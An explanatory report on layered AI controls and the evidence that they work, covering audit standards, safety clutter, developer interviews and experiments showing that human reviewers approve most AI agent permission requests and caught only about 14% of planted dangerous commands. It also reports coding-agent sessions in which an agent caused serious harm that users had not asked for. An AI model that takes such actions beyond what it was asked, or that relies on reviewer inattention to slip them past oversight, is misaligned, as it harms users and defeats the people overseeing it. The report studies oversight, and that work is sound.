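# Layered AI Controls and the Evidence That They Work

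## What is an AI control, and what does it mean for one to work?

Banks, hospitals, insurers and government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft letters, sort applications and answer customers. Some of these systems also send messages, issue refunds or change database records. AI systems make mistakes, and the organisations that run them add controls to limit the damage. An AI control, also called a safeguard, is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct harm from an AI system. Layered controls are several controls on one system, arranged so that one may stop what another misses.

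The term comes from accounting and risk management. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk". A note to the definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways glossary entry *Control*, adds that controls do not always have the effect people intend or assume. A measure therefore counts as a control because of its purpose. Under this definition, a smoke alarm with a flat battery is still a control, and so is a filter that has never stopped anything.

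The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides controls into policies and procedures in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Policies state what management expects, and procedures are the actions that carry the policies out. An organisation can easily have policies without doing much to carry them out.

### Human review, guardrails and audit logs

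Human review means that a person checks, approves or can overrule an AI system's output or action. A loan officer who reads an AI-drafted refusal before the bank posts it can prevent harm. If the officer instead reads a sample of last month's letters, the review can only detect harm, and someone must then correct it by withdrawing the bad letter and reopening the application. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries commentary by law firms, warns that calling all of these arrangements "human review" hides which risk each one can reduce. The problem grows with AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps on their own, because a person who approved the goal may never have approved the agent's changes to records along the way.

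A guardrail is an automatic check or restriction on an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. For example, a shop might run a filter that blocks any chatbot reply containing a credit card number, which prevents the number from being shown. A filter that let the reply through and alerted a supervisor would only detect the problem.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes governing what a model says, through content filters or training, from governing what it does, such as writing to a database or calling other software. The shop's filter checks the chatbot's words but doesn't limit the refunds the chatbot can issue. For that, the shop needs a check at the point where a refund request leaves the AI system, such as a cap on the amount. The paper argues that filters and training cannot replace this kind of check. The argument is about where the check sits, so it applies even to a very good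 filter, but it gives no measure of how much harm a check on actions would prevent.

An audit log is a record of what a system and its users did, kept for later inspection. A clinic's booking assistant might save each request, the version of the model that handled it, the reply and the appointment it made, so that staff can trace a double booking. In *AI*, Mushahwar (2026) tells company lawyers and security chiefs that an organisation should be able to reconstruct the chain from input to model to output to action. A log helps detect problems once somebody reads it, but it does not prevent or correct them by itself. GAO adds that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how promptly correction follows. Its standards tell managers to consider preventive controls first, because these are generally the most cost-efficient and generally work well against fraud and improper payments.

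Logs have a second use, as evidence that other controls ran, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A stored approval shows that a reviewer approved something, but it may not show what the reviewer looked at or why they agreed.

### An insurer with three controls

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to draft 10,000 claim decisions a month. Of these, 200 are wrong because they refuse a claim the insurer should pay, pay one it should refuse, or get the amount wrong. A guardrail screens every draft, a human reviewer reads the drafts that pass, and an audit log records everything.

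A control's catch rate is the share of real errors that it stops, and its miss rate is the share that it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. The guardrail checks far more correct drafts than wrong ones, so each percentage point of catch rate stops 2 wrong drafts, while each percentage point of false alarm rate holds up 98 correct ones. A guardrail with a low false alarm rate can therefore still hold up more correct drafts than wrong ones.

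The reviewer sees only the cases the guardrail let through, so the reviewer's rates have to be calculated from those cases alone. The errors among them may be the hard ones to catch. A forged repair invoice that is good enough to pass the guardrail may well be good enough to pass a person. The insurer would then have a shared failure, in which one cause, or one kind of hard case, defeats several controls together.

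The insurer does not know that there are 200 errors, because its log records only rejections. A reviewer who rejects 40 drafts in a month may have caught most of that month's errors or very few, and some of the 40 drafts may have been correct. To calculate a catch rate, somebody has to find out how many errors there were to catch, for instance by using seeded errors, which are known errors inserted deliberately to see whether a control stops them.

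### Four claims that pass for one

When the insurer tells a regulator or a customer that "outputs receive human review", it could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Name | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer wrote the control down | Stated control | A policy requiring review of every draft that passes the guardrail |
| Somebody built it | Operating control | Software that holds each draft until a trained reviewer accepts or rejects it |
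| It ran as designed | Operating effectiveness | Records of a decision by an authorised reviewer on every such draft, before the letter went out |
| It reduced harm | Outcome effectiveness | Fewer wrong decisions reaching customers than without the reviewer |

Mondaq's article is mostly about the gap between the first claim and the second. A statement that human review is required can be accurate and still omit who reviews, what they see, how long they have, and whether they can reject an output without being penalized at work. The article proposes tracing a control through eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Authority is the element most easily misstated on paper. A reviewer who is allowed to reject anything has little practical authority if they must clear several hundred items by the end of the day.

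Auditors have long made similar distinctions between a control's design, its implementation and its operating effectiveness. For design, *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing US companies' controls over financial reporting, has the auditor judge whether a control would prevent or detect material errors if people with the right authority and competence ran it as prescribed. For implementation, the auditor checks whether the control exists and the organisation has put it to use. For operating effectiveness, GAO asks whether the control ran as designed and when it should have over a period of time, how consistently it ran, and who ran it.

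Suppose the insurer passes on all three counts. Its policy requires review and sets out how to do it. Its software will not release a letter until a trained claims handler has accepted or rejected the draft, and handlers can reject drafts without asking anyone. The log for March contains a handler's decision on every draft that reached review. But suppose some of the wrong drafts apply an exclusion that the insurer dropped from its policies in February. The handler's screen shows the draft, a summary of the claim and a confidence score, but no policy wording. The handler therefore can't see the error and approves the drafts, so those customers get the same letters they would have got without a reviewer.

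An auditor could fairly object that the insurer failed at the design stage. GAO considers a control's design deficient if the control would miss its objective even when it ran as designed, and a control with a deficient design cannot count as operating effectively. On this view, a careful audit already covers the fourth claim. But even if the insurer gave the handler the policy wording and time to read it, so that the design looked sound, the handler might still approve wrong drafts. Someone would have to count them to find out how often this happens, because inspecting screens and job descriptions won't show it.

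Audit procedures stop short of that count. Under *AS 2201*, an auditor can judge a control's design from interviews, observation and documents. A walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish, is ordinarily enough. For operating effectiveness, the PCAOB adds re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again, and ranks it as the strongest of the four kinds of evidence. Re-performance works well in bookkeeping, because a second person who reconciles the same accounts can see whether the first got them right. Redoing a claims review takes more work. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a handler approved a draft, but only someone able to decide the claim correctly can judge whether the handler should have approved it, and that person has to read many correct drafts to find the wrong ones. A random sample of 50 of the insurer's unscreened drafts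 contains one error on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

A clean record doesn't show that a control works either. The PCAOB has auditors rate a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that controls will miss an error, whether or not one has occurred. This is sensible because a company with poor controls can have a lucky year. For the same reason, a year without complaints is weak evidence that the insurer's reviewer is catching anything. Some customers will also never complain about a wrong refusal because they won't find out it was wrong.

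Computer security has a definition that comes closer to covering outcomes. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a *security control assessment* covers whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". But assessors measure that outcome against the system's security requirements, so the result depends a good deal on how those requirements are worded. For example, a reviewer who misses every error still meets a requirement that a person review each output.

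Outcome effectiveness is the stricter question of whether harm is lower with the control than it would have been without it. Harm caused by the control counts too, such as when a handler mistakenly refuses a valid claim that the AI system got right. Answering the question also requires comparing the results with what would have happened in the same month without the reviewer. Nobody observed that, which is probably why so many statements about oversight skip the question. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) finds this omission in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which it says treats human oversight as an effective way to regulate AI without giving evidence for this or clearly defining what the oversight requires.

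A control does not have to satisfy the four claims in order. An experienced claims handler who double-checks anything odd may prevent a lot of harm even if no policy mentions the habit. The PCAOB accepts that some controls leave no documents behind, and that a control can be effective without running perfectly every time. A written policy is still useful because it identifies who is responsible for the control and describes it precisely enough to test.

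### Stone soup

In a European folk tale, a hungry traveller arrives in a village with an empty pot, and the villagers refuse to share their food. The traveller puts stream water and a stone in the pot, sets it over a fire and tells a curious villager that stone soup is wonderful, though this one could use a little garnish. The villager gives a few carrots. Others bring potatoes, onions, meat and butter, and everyone eats well.

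"Governance stone soup" is a critical nickname for AI controls put together in the same way. The software vendor supplied a filter, the legal department had a policy, the IT team was already keeping logs, and a manager had staff who could review the outputs. Critics use the phrase to say that the organisation chose these controls because they were at hand, and that it credits the combination with a level of safety nobody has measured. Both criticisms could be true even if the controls work. The soup in the tale was good because of the vegetables, although the stone got the credit. The villagers could at least taste the result, whereas the insurer cannot tell from its log how many wrong letters would have gone out without the filter or without the handler, and so cannot tell which of them adds nothing.

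The psychologist Alison Gopnik uses a similar phrase, "Stone Soup AI", for something different, which is how companies make AI models. In her account, technology executives bring the algorithm and the public supplies the text and images. Orchard (2025) quotes and disputes this account in *Involuntary Stone Soup AI*, objecting that the executives took the text and images without permission.

Some executives make a similar criticism of AI governance. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports on a panel at the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium, a conference for heads of corporate technology. Speakers said that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks individual AI decisions, creates a false sense of security. Shadman Zafar, chief executive of the investment firm Vibrant Capital, called it "the French fries of AI governance", a comfort food that lets organisations put off the harder work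 of design. The speakers have experience with such systems, so their view deserves some weight, but it is an opinion rather than a measurement of how well human review works. The report's alternative is for people to build and manage the decision logic from a higher level. That would be another control, and the insurer would also have to find out whether it worked.

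## How and why do untested controls accumulate?

An organisation that wants more AI controls has plenty to choose from. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracts 831 separate measures from 13 documents that recommend ways to reduce AI risk, including government guidance, academic reports and a Californian bill. It sorts the measures into four categories and 23 subcategories, which it calls the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy. Almost half of the measures come from two of the documents, one by the British government and one by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

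To get into the database, a measure had to fit the researchers' definition of a mitigation, "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". They did not check whether any measure does this, and they say that the taxonomy leaves out effectiveness, cost and how measures affect one another. In practice, a measure qualified because a document presented it as reducing risk. Four of the 13 documents do not link their measures to particular risks. Those measures are hard to test, because a tester has to know which harm a measure is meant to reduce.

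Some of the recommendations are also vague. All 13 documents refer to risk management, but they define it inconsistently, so two companies could truthfully tell a regulator that they do AI risk management even if their practices have very little in common. In an earlier survey of AI experts that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice.

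*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines what organisations actually did in response to AI incidents, using 9,705 news articles from three public databases. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to identify and label the responses, and checked 300 of the labelled texts by hand. The model found responses in 6,893 articles. Many did not fit the taxonomy, so the paper adds nine subcategories and four new categories. The new categories are restricting or withdrawing the system, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market measures, and "Avoidance & Denial", in which a company rejects responsibility or denies any harm.

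Despite its title, the study records responses and does not measure whether they worked. For an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, it lists YouTube's apology and its removal of more than 50 channels as mitigations. The entry does not show whether children saw fewer such videos afterwards. The taxonomy of mitigations also includes denial, which the researchers describe as a way to limit liability "rather than directly reducing or correcting the underlying harm".

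The study's headline figure, a 67% expansion of the taxonomy, is the number of labels the researchers assigned from the new subcategories (9,629) divided by the number they assigned from the old ones (14,365). The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32. Neither percentage is a success rate for controls, and news coverage would be a poor source for one because reporters have nothing to write about when a control quietly prevents an incident.

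The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on general-purpose AI, with contributions from over 100 experts. It concludes that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited", partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. The gaps it lists include how far organisations can reduce the risks outside the laboratory and how robust safeguards are for different users, including small and medium-sized companies. The review covers research up to December 2025. The incident study came out later but does not fill these gaps.

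### Scores for written promises

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI developers published frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits the results. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, after the scoring. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

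Stelling and colleagues rated what the documents commit each company to, and they say they could not judge whether the company does it or does it well. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a company has a fifth of the governance it needs. A company can score well for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise. It loses marks for writing "may consider" instead of "will", even if its staff always do the thing in question. As an example of a broken promise, the researchers cite xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

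Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. They suggest that this could make companies substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk, but their study does not test that assumption. A company could gain most of those points by rewriting a policy, and the researchers acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation.

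### Thirty-five developers at IBM

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams who build AI agents for customer support, information technology and other uses. Each interview took about an hour. The developers ranked five risks to their product and explained the ranking. They then drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls the team used against each.

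The developers added many kinds of controls. Most of them restrict the agent, check its work or show the user what it did.

| Control | Developers who described it, out of 35 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions, responses or output formats | 15 | Running a predefined workflow instead of letting the agent plan freely |
| Automatic checks on the agent's work | 14 | A second AI agent that compares an explanation with the recommended steps |
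| Ordinary software engineering practice | 14 | Backups, code review, monitoring |
| Traces, notices and source references | 13 | Citations that let a user check a summary |
| Filters on data going in and out | 11 | Swapping personal details for dummy data |
| Access control | 9 | Never combining a confidential sales database with Google Search |
| Limits on tools and surroundings | 8 | Designing actions so that someone can undo them |
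| Human approval | 7 | Asking the user before the agent runs a delete function |
| Narrower goals | 5 | Giving the agent easier problems |
| Time and budget limits | 3 | Stopping an agent after too many attempts |

Ten of the developers struggled to assess the risks. One, who worked on an agent for legal and compliance questions, said there was almost no way to call an answer correct or incorrect. Another could not get enough examples specific to a client's business. Such a team can't calculate a catch rate because it doesn't know which outputs were errors. It can still add controls, and Lee and colleagues found that teams did so without reliable ways to tell whether the controls were sufficient.

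Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many of the automatic checks and filters run on language models, so they share some of the unpredictability they are supposed to limit. One developer said that adding such a check introduces "another point of failure". Another admitted that the team's checking agent, which had too little training on the relevant subject, could not always tell whether an explanation matched the recommended steps. A third called the disclaimer they had put on their product "a crappy solution".

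These remarks support only part of the stone soup criticism. The developers did use whatever was available, but many did not think the result provided much safety, and they were frank about its weaknesses. Overconfidence could still affect how they prioritize risks. Fourteen developers ranked risks partly by how robust they thought their system was, and one considered a risk less urgent because a verification step was already in place. If the team has never measured what that step catches, it may be giving the risk a lower priority without good reason.

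The study has clear limits. IBM is a single large company with its own AI ethics board, and the researchers recruited people who had already worked on risks, so developers elsewhere may be less careful. The researchers also relied on what developers told an interviewer and did not inspect the products. The counts show only how many people raised a point, so some of the other 18 developers may also have found their controls inconsistent. Most importantly, a single round of interviews shows that teams add controls but not how those controls accumulate over the years. The study gives no figures for controls that teams removed.

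The paper contains evidence that developers have reasons not to add controls. Twenty-two of the developers said that reducing risk raised engineering costs, partly because someone has to maintain each control. Twelve said that controls could make the agent perform worse, and nine had put off safety work because of time pressure. Untested controls accumulate anyway, so teams must be under some pressure to add them and must find them hard to test or remove.

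### Why organisations add controls without testing them

Untested controls accumulate partly because success is hard to measure, even for people whose whole job is oversight. In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, universities, governments and nonprofits. Eight of them had an algorithm review board, a committee that examines AI systems during development or before release. Some boards counted reviews, approvals, registered tools or overdue findings. One board in finance treated a lack of public failures as success. Nearly all interviewees found success hard to define, and none could name a threshold for it.

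Five of the eight boards could stop a project. One board counted the issues it caught before deployment, and two interviewees wanted to start tracking mistakes caught in review. But a count of issues caught, like the insurer's log of rejected drafts, leaves out the problems that the control missed. The sample is small and the interviews date from 2023, but they are fairly direct evidence that organisations run AI controls without knowing what the controls achieve.

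The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described this situation in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They distinguished a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation does not do what it announced, from a gap between means and ends, where it does what it announced but the link to its goal is weak or unknown. The insurer had a gap between means and ends when its handlers reviewed every draft without seeing the policy wording. Bromley and Powell argued that such gaps become more common as outsiders press organisations to keep their promises. On this account, an inspector who makes the insurer enforce its review policy will increase the amount of reviewing but may not reduce the number of wrong letters.

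John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), a founding paper in the study of how organisations imitate one another, offers one explanation for why an organisation would adopt a measure with such a weak link to its goal. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures that the outside world regards as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and support, whether or not it improves the work. The insurer's customers can see that it has an AI policy and a human reviewer, as other insurers do, but not how many claims it wrongly refuses. When there is no good evidence about which controls work, copying a respected competitor is easy to defend, and each company that copies makes the control look more like standard practice to the next. Meyer and Rowan also argued that organisations avoid evaluating such structures closely, because a bad result would threaten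 the legitimacy the structures bring.

For AI companies, this explanation is mostly an inference. Outside expectations did influence developers in the IBM interviews. Eleven ranked risks by the consequences of breaking regulations, and some ranked a risk higher because clients worried about it. But Lee and colleagues do not report anyone copying a control for appearances. Hadley and colleagues say in their introduction, but not in their findings, that organisations may borrow from their competitors. Four of their interviewees said that using AI governance as marketing or performance was a problem, so some practitioners suspect this happens, but the interviews don't show how common it is.

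Auditing can add to the pressure. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors in Britain had come to examine organisations' own systems of control more than the work itself. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit, and Power described much of the checking as ritual that produces comfort. An insurer that expects such an audit has a reason to prefer controls that leave a record. Auditors can inspect a log of approvals more easily than they can judge the quality of those approvals, so the insurer gains more from adding another approval step than from testing whether the existing one catches errors. Power's account comes from finance and public services, and it would explain little in Hadley and colleagues' sample, where only two of the 17 interviewees, both in finance, reported impact assessments or external audits of AI. Audits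 may have spread since 2023, but something else must have prompted the controls in most of these organisations.

The evidence for split ownership is better. Fifteen of the IBM developers described limited ownership of risks that came from parts built by other teams or that seemed to lie outside their job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness. The team that built the tool did not prioritise fixing it, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround. An organisation can acquire many controls this way, because each team protects the part it can reach and leaves the source of the problem alone. The insurer's vendor, lawyers, IT staff and claims managers may each have added a sensible control, but none of them has the job of testing the four controls together. The interviews support the claim that ownership of risks is split, but Lee and colleagues did not study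 whether anyone tests the controls together.

A desire to avoid blame would have a similar effect. If a wrong letter reaches the newspapers, a manager who added a second reviewer can cite that as a precaution. But if the manager had tested the reviewer and found that it caught one error in ten, the test results would prove that the insurer knew the control was weak. Managers therefore have a reason to add controls but avoid testing them unless they have the money and authority to fix what the tests find.

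Direct evidence of this motive is hard to find. One IBM developer said that when an agent's results were not reproducible, it was "basically the organization's responsibility", but this may simply describe the developer's job accurately rather than show an attempt to avoid blame. The denials that Popchanovska and colleagues collected show companies protecting themselves after an incident, not how they chose their controls beforehand. Interviews are also a poor way to detect blame avoidance. The researcher who interviewed the IBM developers worked for IBM at the time, and few people would volunteer that they had skipped a test because they feared the result.

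### Why controls stay

Workplace safety researchers call this build-up "safety clutter". Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* credits Drew Rae and colleagues with coining the term in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that organisations carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. Rae's group traced clutter to duplication, to rules that cover too many situations and to rules with too much detail. They argued that all of these arise because adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article on a vendor's website, quotes the researchers as saying that in all the organisations they studied "evidence is not demanded for adding activities".

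The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes the same imbalance in construction, where requirements were easy to add, particularly after an incident or under outside pressure, and difficult to remove. After a serious event, companies often imposed a blanket rule that also covered work where the risk was absent. Some rules stayed in place out of habit after the work had changed. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that was "still there" although it no longer matched what people did.

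The insurer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose it wrongly refuses a large claim after a house fire, a newspaper reports it, and the insurer responds by having a second person review every AI-drafted decision, including those on cracked windscreens. A year later, a manager wants to drop the second review for windscreens. The AI system still produces about 200 wrong drafts a month, and a few will reach customers with or without the second review. But if the manager drops it, the next wrong windscreen letter will look like the manager's fault. The insurer has never measured what the second reviewer catches, so the manager can't show that the letter would have gone out anyway. Keeping the review takes staff time, but that time is spread across the department and no newspaper will report it.

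In this example, the control stays in place partly because nobody has tested it. A measurement showing that the second reviewer catches almost nothing on windscreen claims would give the manager some defence for removing the review. Without one, the decision to remove it depends on who is willing to take responsibility for the next error.

But AI companies may not follow the construction pattern closely, because some have dropped or weakened their controls. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made safety frameworks less specific or less strict without a clear justification, and xAI removed the specific capability thresholds that were in its draft. Hadley and colleagues mention large technology companies that announced responsible AI teams with fanfare and later dismantled them. Of the 17 people they interviewed, 13 named the tension between responsible AI and profit as a challenge.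 Powerful people oppose controls that slow down a product or cost a lot, and fear of blame may not be enough to keep those controls in place.

A plausible guess is that AI organisations keep the controls that cost little and bother nobody, such as disclaimers, policies and logs, and cut the expensive ones. That would be worrying, because a control's cost is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents. But none of these studies followed a set of AI controls over time to see which ones were kept.

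### When it makes sense to add first and test later

A more charitable explanation for much of this behaviour is that organisations using a new technology often have to choose between an untested control and none. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have faced much the same choice. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models might help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards as a precaution. Releasing them without the safeguards would have been hard to defend, but the developers did not know how much the safeguards would reduce the risk.

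The IBM developers also had good reasons to act before they could measure. Thirteen of them said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist. Some of the controls they chose are convincing without an experiment on outcomes. If an agent has no permission to call a delete function, it can't delete anything by that route, and the team mainly needs to check that the block holds. But a disclaimer helps only if users read it and act on it, and the value of an AI agent that checks another agent depends on how often it is right. Teams sometimes hope that several imperfect controls will make up for one another's misses, but whether they do depends on whether they tend to fail on the same cases.

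Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and the research on safety clutter suggests this danger is real. The charitable reading is therefore strongest for a control that is cheap, that addresses a serious harm, and that the organisation can and will remove if it proves useless. It also weakens with time. An insurer that starts using AI drafts is right to have a reviewer check them from the first day, before it has any data. After a year it has sent out more than 100,000 decisions, and it could have paid experienced claims handlers to decide a few thousand of them afresh. The developer of the legal agent, who could not get agreement on what a correct answer was, has a much better excuse for not testing its controls.

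## Does human review catch an AI system's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors, but the share varies widely. In two experiments from 2026, reviewers stopped about 14% of the dangerous or unauthorised actions researchers showed them in one and about 60% in the other. The tasks and working conditions were very different, so neither figure applies to human review in general. Both are well below what a customer would probably assume on hearing that "outputs receive human review".

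### What a reviewer needs

For review to work, the reviewer needs relevant information, enough time, competence, the authority to refuse, and a reason to use that authority. The insurer's handler lacked information when the screen left out the policy wording. If one full-time handler reads nearly 10,000 drafts in a 150-hour working month, each draft gets about a minute.

A competent reviewer knows both the subject and how the AI system goes wrong. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, overseers cannot detect a system's failures unless they understand its inputs, its parts and how it responds to change. Even specialists find it hard to detect failures. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, which write software and can run commands on the developer's computer. Of these developers, 55% found it difficult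 to review large changes and 51% to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for human oversight in which the overseer must be able both to recognise that something is wrong and to change the outcome. Otherwise, they warn, an organisation can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. But they have not tested the framework, and they say that researchers do not yet understand what conditions make oversight work.

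A reviewer's incentives can discourage rejections. If a manager counts how many drafts a claims handler clears, each rejection slows the handler down, because they have to reopen the claim and write an explanation. If the handler approves a wrong draft, the customer may never complain. An insurer could therefore provide the policy wording, time and training that reviewers need and still get very few rejections.

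### Automation bias and fading attention

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's answer. For example, an AI system might draft a refusal of an insurance claim because the damage to a roof looks like ordinary wear, and show a confidence score of 96%. A claims handler who would otherwise have recognised storm damage in the photographs may discount that evidence. Automation bias can also make a person overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

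Fading attention is a separate problem from automation bias, and it gets worse when errors are rare. If 1 draft in 100 is wrong, a handler will often read dozens of good drafts in a row and learn, correctly, that the next one is probably fine, so reading it closely feels like wasted effort. Both problems appear in a log as an approval, but they need different remedies. A shorter shift may help a handler who has stopped reading, but it won't help one who reads the whole draft and then defers to the machine.

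In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how people use algorithmic risk scores, which some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a hearing. Online participants made these predictions with the help of a score. Their predictions were less accurate than the scores alone, and they were poor at judging how accurate the scores were. Their use of the scores also raised the predicted risk for Black defendants and lowered it for white ones. The participants were not judges, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well courts use the scores, but it does show that a person reviewing a system's output can add errors.

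In 2022 Green reviewed government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Green also worried that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

Experienced professionals do not necessarily catch an AI system's errors. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people who work in hiring and lending made decisions with AI advice. They were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. They would have needed to notice a pattern across many applicants, which is difficult when reviewing one application at a time.

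### When a person makes the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from experiments comparing people working with AI to people or AI working alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

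Most of the AI in those experiments predates chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or produces images, and found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI system alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

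A company can easily mistake the larger body of results, which shows that people decide better with AI than alone, for evidence that its reviewers improve on the AI. Suppose an insurer's claims handler decides 95% of claims correctly alone, the AI system decides 98% correctly alone, and the two together decide 97% correctly. The handler does better with AI, but the insurer makes more wrong decisions than it would without a reviewer, because the handler changes more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

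The averages do not show that this happens to reviewers in general. In some of the experiments' tasks, people were better than the AI, so a shortfall there means that the AI made a capable person worse. The experiments also cover many kinds of joint work, including creative work, so they don't isolate a person who can only approve or reject. Results varied widely, and about 94% of the variation behind the 0.35 figure reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

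### What approval rates show

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, which produces a lot of data on human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%, and the company took this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

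A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is missing errors, because most of the requests may deserve approval. Suppose the insurer has no guardrail and its handler reads all 10,000 drafts, of which 200 are wrong. A perfect handler would approve 98% of them. A handler who approved 97% would reject 300 drafts, which could include all 200 wrong ones. But a handler who rejected 300 drafts at random would have the same approval rate and catch only about 6 of the wrong ones. Like the insurer's count of rejected drafts, the approval rate doesn't show how many errors the handler caught.

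Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This shows that users are willing to refuse the agent, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Users' settings suggest that they find the permission requests a nuisance. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the agent to stop asking before it ran shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

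Self-reports suggest that people don't always check an AI agent's permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described checking every request as "exhausting".

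But 77% of the same group said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Skimming requests to read files and examining requests to delete them is a sensible use of limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

### Two experiments with known bad actions

Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor and told only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those it let through.

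The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fading attention could explain this drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The published account does not give the testers' false alarm rate, which is how often they refused safe commands.

The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic was promoting the automated check. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people may take more care when protecting their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

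Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This measure is closer to real outcomes than those most companies publish. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference could partly reflect who chose manual approval and what they were working on. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

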